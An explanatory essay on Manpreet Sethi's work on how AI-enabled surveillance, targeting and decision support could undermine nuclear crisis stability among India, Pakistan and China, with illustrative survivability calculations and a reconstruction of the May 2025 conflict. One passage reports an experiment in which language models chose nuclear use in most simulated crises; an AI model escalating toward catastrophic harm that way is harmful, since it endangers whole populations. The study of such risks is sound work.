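# Manpreet Sethi on AI and crisis stability among India, Pakistan and China

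## Sethi's work and the three-way nuclear relationship

Manpreet Sethi is an Indian scholar of nuclear strategy based in New Delhi. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can upset the balance between nuclear-armed states even where people decide whether to launch, because AI systems increasingly collect and interpret the information those people use. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) expects the effect to be worst in a crisis, when a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early.

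Sethi began working on AI after more than two decades of work on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Her biography at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, *Dr Manpreet Sethi*, lists a doctorate in 1997 and a 2009 book on India's nuclear strategy that many military colleges treat as essential reading. She has led the centre's nuclear security project for twenty years and runs a course on nuclear strategy that more than 1,600 Indian officers have attended. The Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons, commended her in 2022.

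She also belongs to the international arms control community. She is senior research adviser at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former officials and scholars, and BASIC's *Dr Manpreet Sethi* lists her as a non-resident fellow of that British think tank. In July 2024, Starkey (2024) announced her appointment to the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock each year. Her writing reflects both sides of this career. She considers India's nuclear doctrine the most sensible of the three in her region, and she ultimately wants nuclear weapons abolished.

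Sethi calls India, Pakistan and China together "Southern Asia" ("South Asia" usually leaves China out). In June 2022, she and Matthew Bunn of Harvard's Belfer Center began co-chairing a working group on how a nuclear war might start. The group's work led to an edited volume, *Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia* (Sethi 2024), with two chapters by Indian authors, two by Pakistanis and one by an American. She and Bunn approached Chinese experts several times but received no papers from them. She later helped assemble *Operation Sindoor* (2025), a CAPSS monograph on the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

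### Deterrence and stability

A state deters an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from retaliation will outweigh anything the attack could gain. The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, so each state wants a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Mobile missiles and submarines help because they are hard to find. Counterforce attacks directly threaten this capability because they target the adversary's nuclear forces and their command instead of its cities.

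Sethi (2024) uses the American strategist Thomas Schelling's definition of stability in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, an article for the magazine *Arms Control Today*. Schelling considered a nuclear relationship stable "when neither in striking first can destroy the other's ability to strike back". This definition concerns capabilities, but in a crisis leaders act on what they believe about those capabilities.

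Crisis stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose one government suspects that its rival could destroy most of its missiles. It can live with that suspicion in quiet times, but once it thinks an attack may be hours away, it has a reason to fire the missiles before it might lose them. The rival can see this, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner. Sethi uses the familiar phrase "use them or lose them" for this pressure.

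Sethi most fears inadvertent escalation, a slide towards nuclear use that neither side intended. She calls it inadvertent even though somebody has to give the order, which some would say makes any such use deliberate. She reasons that the order would come through panic or a misreading of the other side, after an unexpected series of events.

### Whom each state deters

The Cold War had two opposing arsenals, whereas in Southern Asia each nuclear state has a different set of adversaries to deter, as Sethi (2022) explains in *Contemporary Nuclear Dynamics in Southern Asia*. China builds its nuclear forces mainly with the United States in mind, and India second. India has to deter both China and Pakistan. Pakistan says it deters only India, and it wants its nuclear weapons to deter India's larger conventional forces as well as its nuclear ones. China and Pakistan cooperate on nuclear and missile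 technology, and Indian planners worry about a two-front war.

This arrangement makes most attempts to negotiate fail. Pakistan has proposed a restraint agreement that would also cover conventional arms, but India will not accept limits on an army that it also needs against China. China sees its main threat outside the region and refuses nuclear talks with India, saying that India has no standing as a nuclear weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a result, in Sethi's account, neither of the two pairs of adversaries (nuclear dyads) has a strategic dialogue.

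The countries' doctrines differ, as do their targets. India and China both declare no first use, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. The Indian government set out its version in 2003, together with "credible minimum deterrence", and IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* notes that it has acknowledged no formal change since. Indian doctrine threatens massive retaliation against any nuclear use, however small. On this view, no nuclear weapon is "tactical", because every nuclear explosion would have strategic effects.

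Pakistan makes no such pledge. Its policy of full-spectrum deterrence aims to deter India at the strategic, operational and battlefield levels, with missiles that range from very short-range ones to those that reach 2,750 kilometres and cover all of India. Sethi accepts that India's conventional superiority drives this policy, but also argues that Pakistan supports militant groups that attack India and needs a credible threat of first use to keep India from retaliating. This is the mainstream view in New Delhi. Pakistan, in turn, accuses India of sponsoring terrorism on Pakistani soil and regards the status of Kashmir as the root of the conflict.

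Sethi's other main complaint about India's neighbours is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, bases or command systems. An enemy who bombs a conventional missile unit may hit nuclear missiles by mistake, and the side under attack may conclude that a nuclear war has begun. She believes China mixes its forces on purpose to make the United States hesitate to strike at all, and Pakistan keeps dual-use missiles to make India hesitate too. In the opening chapter of Sethi's monograph, Tanvi Kulkarni of APLN imagines an Indian air strike during a limited conflict that hits a mobile launcher and sets off its nuclear warhead. Pakistan then mistakes the explosion for a deliberate nuclear attack. Kulkarni rates the scenario as highly plausible, though she calls such ratings speculative.

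The motive is less certain than Sethi makes it. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out that one missile for both roles may cost less than two, and that the risks of sharing a base may be unintended. They also count India among the five states with dual-capable missiles in service. Sethi's 2022 paper contrasts India's openness with the ambiguity of China and Pakistan and attributes dual-use systems only to those two, which makes the problem look more one-sided than it is.

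### The arsenals since 2024

In November 2024 Sethi put China's arsenal at nearly 500 warheads and India's and Pakistan's at about 170 each. Those figures are now out of date, mainly because the estimate for China has risen. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, India 190 and Pakistan 170, which raises the combined total from roughly 850 to 980.

These are all outside estimates, since none of the three governments publishes its numbers. In July 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimated in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has 620 warheads, but two people worked on both counts, so their agreement is not an independent check. They can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

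In a crisis, how quickly warheads can be launched may matter more than how many there are. The contributors to Sethi's monograph thought a false alarm was unlikely to lead to nuclear use, and Sethi suggested this was because the three countries have traditionally not kept their weapons ready to launch within minutes. That tradition may be weakening. Kristensen and Korda think that China may have placed up to 34 warheads with operational forces, and that India may have placed a small number on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. They add that both countries may at times have put warheads on high alert. The great majority of Chinese warheads are still in storage, and the Indian government has not acknowledged any deployment.

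### Firmer deterrence, riskier crises

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Sethi declines to give a single answer when asked whether the region has become more stable since then. She thinks deterrence is stronger. All three states now have a secure second-strike capability and none has a defence that could stop the others' missiles, so none could disarm another. This has made a planned nuclear attack less likely.

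She does not fully support this claim. Her article lists the new missiles and submarines but does not work out how much of each country's force would survive an attack by each rival. The claim is doubtful for Pakistan, whose sea-based weapons are still in development and testing, according to Kristensen and Korda. Pakistan would therefore have to retaliate with aircraft and land-based missiles.

Her evidence on crises is more concrete. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers disguised as militants occupied Indian positions at Kargil in Kashmir. She writes that Pakistan's leaders believed their new nuclear weapons would protect them from a military response. India responded, but limited its operations because of the nuclear danger. In 2019, after a deadly attack on Indian paramilitary police, India bombed what it called terrorist infrastructure at Balakot. Its fighter aircraft had not entered Pakistani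 territory since the war of 1971. Pakistan answered with an air raid and said it had deliberately dropped its bombs on open ground.

Sethi credits both governments for holding back in 2019, but she notes that each crisis has gone a little further than the one before. She attributes this to more nationalist politics, angry social media, the temperament of individual leaders and a wider choice of weapons. She is particularly worried about riskier strategies in all three countries (including India's growing appetite for military action), the lack of dialogue, and new technology, above all surveillance that allows precise attacks. As armed forces improve, she expects leaders to grow more confident that they can use force and still control what follows.

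The May 2025 conflict, six months after the article appeared, fits both parts of the pattern. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. Both sides also took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

Sethi considers the India-Pakistan dyad less stable than the India-China one, and reports in the 2024 monograph that this is the common view. Terrorist attacks set off crises between India and Pakistan, and because they hit the public directly, they put any Indian government under pressure to act. India and China dispute high, thinly populated land that matters less in domestic politics. Their doctrines are also similar, and neither government made nuclear threats during the border standoff that began in 2020.

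The comparison with Pakistan is persuasive as far as triggers go. The verdict on China has less support, because the monograph has no Chinese contributor to explain how Beijing would interpret an Indian move. Some of the conditions behind that verdict are also changing. Sethi writes that crises between India and China have become more frequent over the past decade, and Kristensen and Korda describe China as developing a missile posture similar to the Russian and American practice of keeping missiles on high alert against a pre-emptive attack. China could keep a no-first-use pledge under such a posture, but it would have less time to check whether a warning was real.

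### How AI entered her writing

AI first appears as a minor item in Sethi (2020), an October APLN brief titled *Mounting Nuclear Risks*. She names three technologies that could lead to an unintended nuclear war. She discusses hypersonic missiles and cyber attacks on command systems first, and gives AI one paragraph. There she worries about "automaticity" in retaliation, because states might hand more of the response to machines if a response that no human can call off looks like a stronger deterrent. She adds that nobody yet understands how such systems would behave in a real crisis.

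Sethi discusses AI in a few lines of the introduction to the 2024 monograph, as part of a list of new technologies. She writes that armed forces adopt it to make better and faster decisions, but that it may speed up battle and introduce "poorly understood biases and problems" when each side already assumes the worst of the other.

The January 2026 brief is her first extended treatment of the subject, covering threats to the survival of nuclear forces, interference with their command, shorter decision times and exaggerated beliefs about a rival's AI. She now focuses on software that advises decision-makers rather than on automated retaliation. A government can promise to keep a human in charge of the launch order and still let AI find the targets and sort the warnings that reach that human.

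Sethi used the same reasoning before she turned to AI. In 2020 she argued that hypersonic missiles could push a state with a small arsenal into launching on warning, for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. In 2024 she made a similar argument about attacks through space or cyberspace, and she now applies it to AI. The brief is therefore consistent with the rest of her work. But whether AI can find hidden missiles or rush a leader into a mistake is a question about the technology, and on that Sethi relies mostly on earlier think-tank reports.

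A wider gap separates her writing on AI from her writing on the region. The 2026 brief discusses nuclear-armed states in general. The one nuclear weapon it describes in any detail is a Russian underwater drone. Its analysis never mentions India or Pakistan, and mentions China only in connection with diplomacy. Her 2022 paper on the triangle does not mention AI, and the *Arms Control Today* article refers to autonomous weapons and better surveillance without discussing AI. APLN's *Manpreet Sethi*, a dated list of her publications, has no title from 2020 to 2024 that contains the term. Any statement about how AI would affect a crisis between India and Pakistan, or India and China, is therefore an inference from two bodies of work that she has barely connected. Others have begun to address the regional question. For example, APLN's commentary *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*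 discusses AI in the conventional forces of India and Pakistan.

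## AI surveillance and the fear of a disarming first strike

Sethi's first worry about AI is that it could find hidden nuclear weapons. In the January 2026 brief, she starts from assured retaliation, which mobile missiles and submarines protect only while an attacker cannot locate them.

Sethi thinks AI could weaken this protection by improving both the search for targets and the strike. Militaries find and follow targets through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Software can quickly combine data from many sensors, notice patterns that analysts would miss and match each target to a weapon. She writes that pattern recognition might expose mobile missiles or even track submarines in the deep ocean, but she presents this as something people envisage and cites no trial in which a system has done it.

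Sethi writes that a government that feels exposed may keep its weapons ready to launch within minutes or plan to strike first. It may also build countermeasures such as Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that she says can steer itself past American defences. The example fits her argument loosely, because getting a warhead past defences is a different problem from keeping it safe until launch.

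Any of this could happen even if the AI does not work and never finds a submarine. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who thought AI might be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". A state that believes it is far behind in AI may threaten to use nuclear weapons early to make up for its weakness, while one that believes it is ahead may trust its systems too much. Either belief could be false. This part of her argument is hard to test, since outsiders rarely learn what a government believed about its rival's software.

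However, Sethi argues that some deterrence will remain however good AI becomes, because no attacker can be certain of destroying everything. She warns that a state could be making "a huge miscalculation" if it trusts in a splendid first strike that leaves the adversary unable to retaliate.

### What survives an attack

A simple calculation shows how much protection that uncertainty gives. The numbers are illustrative and not Sethi's. Suppose a country has 50 missile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is the chance of destroying one launcher, raised to the 50th power. The table also includes three cases in which these assumptions fail.

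| Attack on 50 launchers | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of destroying each, independently | 5 | 0.5% |
| 98% chance of destroying each, independently | 1 | 36% |
| 90% chance that the whole attack works, 10% that it all fails | 5 | 90% |
| 98% chance for each, but the attacker never finds 5 launchers | 5.9 | 0% |
| 90% chance for each, but 50 identical decoys draw half the shots | 27.5 | Almost 0% |

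Against 50 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 90% to 98% makes a completely successful strike about seventy times as likely. Linked failures matter even more. If a single AI system draws up the whole target list, the strike could destroy every launcher or none, depending on whether the list is correct. With a 90% chance that the list is correct, the average number of survivors is still five, but the attacker has a 90% chance of facing no retaliation.

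Decoys and undiscovered launchers help the defender. Surveillance software could reduce this advantage by distinguishing real launchers from decoys, but it cannot find launchers that satellites have not photographed. It must also track launchers as they move, because a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost seven kilometres away by the time a missile with a ten-minute flight arrives.

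The two sides may draw opposite conclusions from the same odds. With a 98% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker still faces a 64% chance that at least one survives to fire back, which should deter any sane leader. The defender sees a 36% chance of losing every launcher. It also doesn't know the attacker's true success rate, which gives it reason to plan for the worst. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival has the 98% system and otherwise assumes a 90% success rate, its estimated risk of total loss is about 8%, and nearly all of that comes from the less likely case.

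Sethi's limit therefore does more to discourage a deliberate attack than to reassure the potential victim. Still, a state that fears being disarmed has more reason to scatter its launchers and raise their readiness than to fire them, because firing first would make retaliation almost certain, while the feared attack might never come.

### Military AI in the three countries

Most of the public evidence is about AI that could help with surveillance, with very little about AI that has found nuclear weapons. The most detailed inventory is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a SIPRI survey of official, technical and press reports. Many of its entries describe systems that might use AI. For example, its summary lists China's DF-26 missile among systems with AI-enabled functions, but the main text says only that AI pattern recognition would improve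 the missile's ability to hit moving ships.

China has the most relevant equipment in service. In 2022 it fitted its commercial Jilin-1 satellite with AI that reportedly identifies small objects with 95% precision. In the usual technical sense, this means that 95 of every 100 objects the software flags are genuine. The figure doesn't measure how many objects the software misses, and missed launchers would ruin a disarming strike. China's Taijing-4 03 radar satellite, which analysts believe carries AI processors for identifying targets, has taken images of an American naval base. Another AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier, which is far easier to find than a missile lorry or a submerged submarine.

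Other Chinese projects are at an earlier stage, or their results are unknown. In 2020, military units and state institutes ordered systems that combine satellite data, and the armed forces also ordered underwater drones. Some analysts connect such drones with an alleged "Underwater Great Wall" for gathering intelligence and hunting submarines. These orders do not establish that China can track submarines across an ocean.

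India's documented uses of AI are more ordinary. The head of a government missile laboratory said in 2025 that it uses AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. Saalman also lists an AI processor that speeds up image analysis on the nuclear-capable Rafale fighter. Indian Rafales may not have this upgrade, because the trade report cited for it dates from November 2024, after the delivery period given for the aircraft. India is still developing the Ghatak stealth combat drone and several underwater drones. No Indian system in the survey has the stated purpose of tracking Pakistani missile launchers.

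Saalman does not cover Pakistan. Sahar Khan's commentary for APLN says AI is spreading rapidly through the conventional forces of both India and Pakistan but does not yet run nuclear launch systems in either country. *South Asia's AI arms race*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, says both countries are adding AI to their armed forces, India in particular. This is thin evidence for measuring a gap in military AI between the two countries, though a government could still believe there is one.

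### Pressure from Washington to Islamabad

Applying Sethi's survivability argument to a particular pair of countries is an inference. The clearest local parallel comes from China and concerns the United States. Saalman describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who wrote that AI reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears of American technology for tracking mobile launchers. They argued that AI could do harm by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even without removing the ability to retaliate. Sethi makes much the same argument eight years later.

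The Tsinghua authors also thought a defender could protect itself by attacking the enemy's sensors, fooling its software or hardening its own missile silos. They even thought better reconnaissance might calm a crisis by giving distrustful governments more reliable information. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) similarly expect that rivals may use new technologies to restore the balance those technologies upset, though they admit it is not yet clear how. Sethi mentions countermeasures mainly as a source of further rivalry. She gives less attention to the possibility that a state with better decoys would feel less need to keep its weapons on hair-trigger alert.

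China's response to the United States affects India, and India's response affects Pakistan. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar at the University of Lahore, calls this a "strategic chain" in *Technological Determinism and Challenges to Deterrence in Southern Asia* (2022), using a term from an earlier paper by Robert Einhorn and Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu. She places the United States at the head of the chain and Pakistan at its end. On this account, an American advance in tracking Chinese launchers could eventually lead to more Pakistani missiles, even though the tracking was never aimed at Pakistan. *Cascades of Competition* (Das, 2025) likewise describes nuclear build-ups spreading through the region from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

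The chain explains the direction of the pressure better than its strength. Akhtar calls the arms race "deterministic" and says Pakistan did not choose it, which leaves governments little room to decide how far to follow. Sethi wrote in 2024 that India's focus on assured retaliation had freed it from any panic about adding warheads, and she attributed China's expansion to political ambition as well as fear of American weapons. Tellis (2022), in *Striking Asymmetries*, accepts that the chain exists but says this conventional wisdom hides a more complex reality. India's estimated arsenal has also grown far more slowly than China's since 2024.

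Akhtar and Sethi nevertheless agree on part of the problem. Their joint *Washington Quarterly* article, *Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), considers why new technologies are triggering an arms race between the region's nuclear dyads. It is unusual for an Indian and a Pakistani strategist to start from a shared diagnosis. In her own paper, Akhtar worries less about hidden missiles than about cyber attacks and disinformation.

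Tellis judges nuclear stability between India and China to be relatively high, but warns that China's increasingly accurate shorter-range missiles could threaten India's deterrent. The outcome would depend on how many of these missiles China deploys and how well India hides its reserves. AI could make those reserves easier to find. The threat to submarines is more distant, but India may have warheads on only one at a time. If China found that submarine, India would lose its whole deployed nuclear force at sea.

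### The dispute over Indian counterforce

Pakistan has the most immediate reason to fear a disarming strike. Whether India wants the ability to carry one out has been in dispute since 2017. That year Vipin Narang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Washington conference that India might not let Pakistan use nuclear weapons first. He suggested that India could open with a "comprehensive counterforce strike" to disarm Pakistan completely.

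Clary and Narang developed the case in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), an article in *International Security*. They begin with the dilemma India would face if Pakistan used a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. Many people doubt that an Indian leader would carry out the threat of massive retaliation, which would kill millions of civilians. A limited nuclear response would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities. Some Indian policymakers therefore seem drawn to the option of destroying Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, of which perhaps several dozen are on land.

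As evidence, they note that India has been acquiring more accurate missiles at higher readiness, more surveillance platforms and missile defences, which they consider more than retaliation alone requires. They also cite serving and retired officials who argued, in a private capacity, that pre-emptive strikes on Pakistan's forces would be permissible. They do not see the same shift in India's strategy against China, which they think India still deters by threatening to destroy cities.

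In a shorter policy brief, Clary and Narang (2019) judged India to be "far from achieving the ability to execute counterforce strikes" against Pakistan's nuclear forces. They thought that merely pursuing the option would encourage an arms race and give both sides reasons to strike first. Their judgement predates most of the AI that Saalman describes, but nothing in Saalman's survey shows that India has since solved the problem of finding mobile launchers.

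Pakistani authors tend to treat the Indian ambition as established. *Emerging Technologies and the Threat to South Asian Security*, published in the Pakistani journal *CISS Insight*, reports concerns that AI could allow precise strikes on hidden and mobile targets. In *Deciphering Strategic Stability in the Age of Speed*, Hamdan Khan (2025) expects India's planned hypersonic weapons to strengthen its "counterforce temptations" by endangering Pakistan's land-based missiles and aircraft. But Khan does not expect the weapons to overturn the strategic balance, because Pakistan would act to protect its forces.

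Steps India may take to protect itself can look threatening to Pakistan. Warheads on a submarine are harder for China to destroy, and Sethi counts the sea-based force as part of assured retaliation. But when SIPRI estimated that India had deployed 12 warheads, former Pakistani ambassador Zamir Akram (2026) called deployment "a dangerous escalatory step" in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*.

The Indian side argues that outsiders are mistaking better equipment for a new strategy. A reply to Narang in War on the Rocks called his claim "startling" and argued that India's no-first-use policy had not changed. The scepticism has a long history in India. General K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief quoted in a Stimson Center essay, dismissed the dangers of "disarming first strikes" between small nuclear powers as "think-tank myths". Sethi took a similar line in *Perceptions of India's Nuclear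 Capability Buildup* (The Diplomat, April 2019), whose subtitle compares the search for new Indian intentions to "ghost hunting".

Much of India's equipment could serve either retaliation or a disarming first strike, so it is not enough to establish which one India intends. Sethi says India builds missile defences to keep its nuclear forces safe for retaliation. Clary and Narang point out that the same defences could stop the few Pakistani missiles that survived an Indian strike. In the example of 50 launchers, a 90% chance of destroying each leaves five on average. If each survivor fired one missile and Indian defences stopped 80% of them, the chance that Pakistan's retaliation failed completely would rise from 0.5% to 36%. According to Sethi, no such defence exists in the region today, which is a good reason to doubt that India could disarm Pakistan.

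India's intentions are harder to judge. Clary and Narang show that influential Indians have considered pre-emption, but not that any government has adopted it. They also argue that India could adopt it without changing its public doctrine, so official silence is not evidence against their theory. Sethi's account fits the declared policy and India's fairly slow build-up, but it explains less well why former senior officials keep raising an option she thinks India does not want.

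The logic of Sethi's own AI brief implies that Pakistan's beliefs could be dangerous even if she is right about India. AI may make those beliefs harder to correct, because Pakistan can roughly count Indian missiles and satellites but cannot see how well Indian software interprets the images.

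## Faster decisions, command systems and unintended escalation

Software that finds a missile launcher sooner also lets an attacker hit it sooner. Sethi worries about this speed as well as the loss of hiding places, and the worry applies to conventional military targets as much as nuclear ones.

Armed forces divide an attack into six steps: finding a possible target, fixing its exact position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking, and assessing the damage. Sethi argues that AI can speed up the whole sequence. Her example is automatic target recognition, in which software trained on images identifies many targets at once. When one side strikes faster, the other has to respond faster, and both may escalate several times before either tries to stop. Leaders lose time they might have used to think of an alternative or let diplomats work.

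She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political way out. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. But the blockade was also dangerous. American ships enforcing it dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the submarine's captain did not have the extra time that the blockade had given Kennedy.

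### More time or less

Sethi concedes that AI could also give leaders a fuller picture earlier, leaving them more time to decide. She does not say which effect would be stronger.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends largely on what sets the deadline. Suppose a government has to answer an attack within 60 minutes, and its analysts need 40 minutes to work out what happened, leaving its leaders 20 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to 10 minutes gives them 50. But if the enemy has similar software and can strike again after 15 minutes, they have only five, less than the 20 they had before either side used AI.

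A government has to decide before an incoming missile lands only if it fears that it could not retaliate afterwards. A country with well-protected forces can wait for the missile to land and find out what it was. As Sethi wrote in 2024, deterrence depends on the certainty of retaliation, not its speed. India's no-first-use doctrine fits this well. Pakistan is in a harder position because it threatens to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional defeat, so the pace of the conventional fighting could determine how quickly it has to decide. The point about Pakistan is an inference from Sethi's argument.

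The AI Frontiers commentary warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which evade sensors until late in their flight, could cut warning time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. India and Pakistan are so close that their leaders may have only a few minutes of warning anyway. AI cannot reduce this warning time much further, but it could still speed up the conventional fighting that leads to such a warning.

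### Advice and the human choice

The same commentary argues that no leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war, because politicians trust their own judgement too much to hand over the decision and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. It cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It therefore gives little weight to a King's College London experiment in which language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises.

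However, there may be a strategic reason to automate the launch decision. Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026), in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, discuss how this could make a nuclear threat more credible. An enemy who doubts that a leader would give the order has less reason to doubt that a machine would launch.

Sethi's reply to the objection is about decision support and does not depend on anyone automating a launch. A prime minister who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may still be shown a map on which software has mistaken a fuel lorry for a missile launcher.

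Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, supports her on this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and conventional weapons, was almost certain. He thought leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which gets worse under stress and time pressure.

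This reply is convincing, and the commentary reaches a similar conclusion. Its author thinks AI makes war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Judging how safe a human decision is would require knowing how often the software is wrong and whether anyone has time to check it, and governments do not publish either.

### Intrusion, fake messages and broken codes

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, systems and links through which leaders receive warnings and order or restrain their nuclear forces. They have to ensure that weapons fire when a leader gives a valid order (positive control) and never otherwise (negative control). Sethi fears that an intruder could undermine both by intercepting messages, sending false ones or gaining access to launch codes. An intruder might also find out where the weapons are. She thinks even a suspected intrusion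 could raise the risk of escalation.

She also worries about deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio recordings made to deceive. Her example is a fake video of a national leader making a nuclear threat. Even if the video doesn't fool the other government's intelligence service, it could convince the public or a television channel, and leaders may then have to spend scarce time denying it or face demands to respond.

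She mistakenly blames "AI advances in quantum computing" for the threat to encryption. Quantum computing is a separate technology, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. AI might help engineers build one, but the threat would exist without AI.

AI can also threaten encryption by finding flaws in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how the AI company's researchers had used one of its models to improve attacks on two algorithms: HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

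More serious findings followed. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to such encryption faster, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

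Nobody has shown a link between these weaknesses and any nuclear command system. The companies' statement does not mention one, and armed forces can protect important connections with private lines and secret keys distributed in advance. Still, the announcement makes Sethi's general fear more plausible than it was when she wrote. It could also increase the suspicion she describes, because Chinese officials now know that the US government has unpublished details of weaknesses.

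### Nine pathways to nuclear use

Sethi and Bunn gave contributors to Sethi's 2024 monograph nine possible pathways to nuclear use, which help show where these dangers might matter. They did not connect each pathway to AI, so the second column of the table is an inference from Sethi's later brief.

| Pathway | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|
| To stop a feared conventional defeat | Faster strikes make defeat seem closer |
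| To achieve a military breakthrough | Little direct effect |
| When nuclear weapons in the field face destruction or seizure | Better tracking puts them in more danger |
| In the belief that nuclear war is inevitable and striking first would help | Leaders have less time to question the belief |
| After a false alarm or nuclear accident | Software misreads a warning |
| After misjudging the other side's intention to launch | Software or a fake message suggests an attack |
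| After a terrorist act during a crisis | Fabricated evidence points to the wrong culprit |
| As a last act of revenge | Little direct effect |
| For domestic reasons, such as a leader's personality or friction with the military | Fake media increase public anger |

Sethi adds a "use them or lose them" pathway to escalation, triggered by attacks through space or cyberspace. Her later worries about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) fit here better than under false alarms, because an attack on the command system might be real even if no nuclear attack was coming.

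The contributors rated false alarms, surprise attacks and unauthorised launches as unlikely, and all of them thought nuclear use was most likely in an intense crisis. Most thought nuclear use of any kind improbable, among other reasons because leaders know how close together and densely populated their countries are. More than one, however, singled out the risk of inadvertent use after a misreading of the other side or a breakdown in a country's own chain of command. AI therefore seems most dangerous in a crisis that is already under way.

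An accident in March 2022 shows why the timing matters. India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no warhead, flew for about seven minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it but could not know why India had fired it. India did not use the hotline between the two armies to give a prompt warning, and took two days to admit publicly that the missile was Indian.

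In her chapter of the monograph, Kulkarni imagines a worse version of the 2022 accidental launch, in which a similar missile hits a military target and Pakistan mistakes it for a nuclear attack. She rates this as moderately plausible. In 2022 the countries were at peace and Pakistan waited. AI might have helped its officers by quickly establishing that there was only one missile and where it would land, but they would still have needed India to tell them that the launch was an accident.

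### Four days in May 2025

The conflict of May 2025 is the best available test of these arguments, although it tests Sethi's claims about speed and surveillance better than her claims about AI. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended the treaty governing the shared rivers of the Indus basin, and Pakistan tested two missiles, one nuclear-capable.

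In *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, Ladwig (2026) reconstructs the fighting from official statements, press reports and satellite images. Golani (2025) gives the Indian view in *Rewriting the India Pakistan Rulebook*, the CAPSS monograph for which Sethi wrote the chapter on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

| Date | Main events | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites that it links to militants, and the two air forces fight at long range | India says it avoided civilians, while Pakistan says the strikes killed 31. Pakistan claims six Indian aircraft; images suggest at least two losses |
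| 7–9 May | Pakistan sends waves of drones, and India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars | Pakistan denied sending drones until the last night of the conflict |
| 10 May | India strikes air bases and other military sites in two waves, and Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles and large attack drones | Golani counts eleven bases hit; a *Washington Post* analysis found damage at six airfields |
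| 10 May, later | Both sides stop | India says Pakistan's military asked for a ceasefire directly, while Pakistan credits President Trump's mediation |

Unmanned weapons drove much of the escalation. Ladwig cites estimates of more than 300 Pakistani drones in the first large night attack and about 600 in the second, many of them cheap decoys. India attacked radars with loitering munitions, which circle until they detect a target and then dive into it. In *South Asia’s Escalation Problem in 2026*, a commentary for Pakistan's Jinnah Institute, Humayun (2026) says this was the first time both countries had used armed drones and loitering munitions against each other at once. Humayun fears that such weapons make it politically easier to use force. Both sides also carried out cyber attacks, but many were unsophisticated and both defended themselves fairly well.

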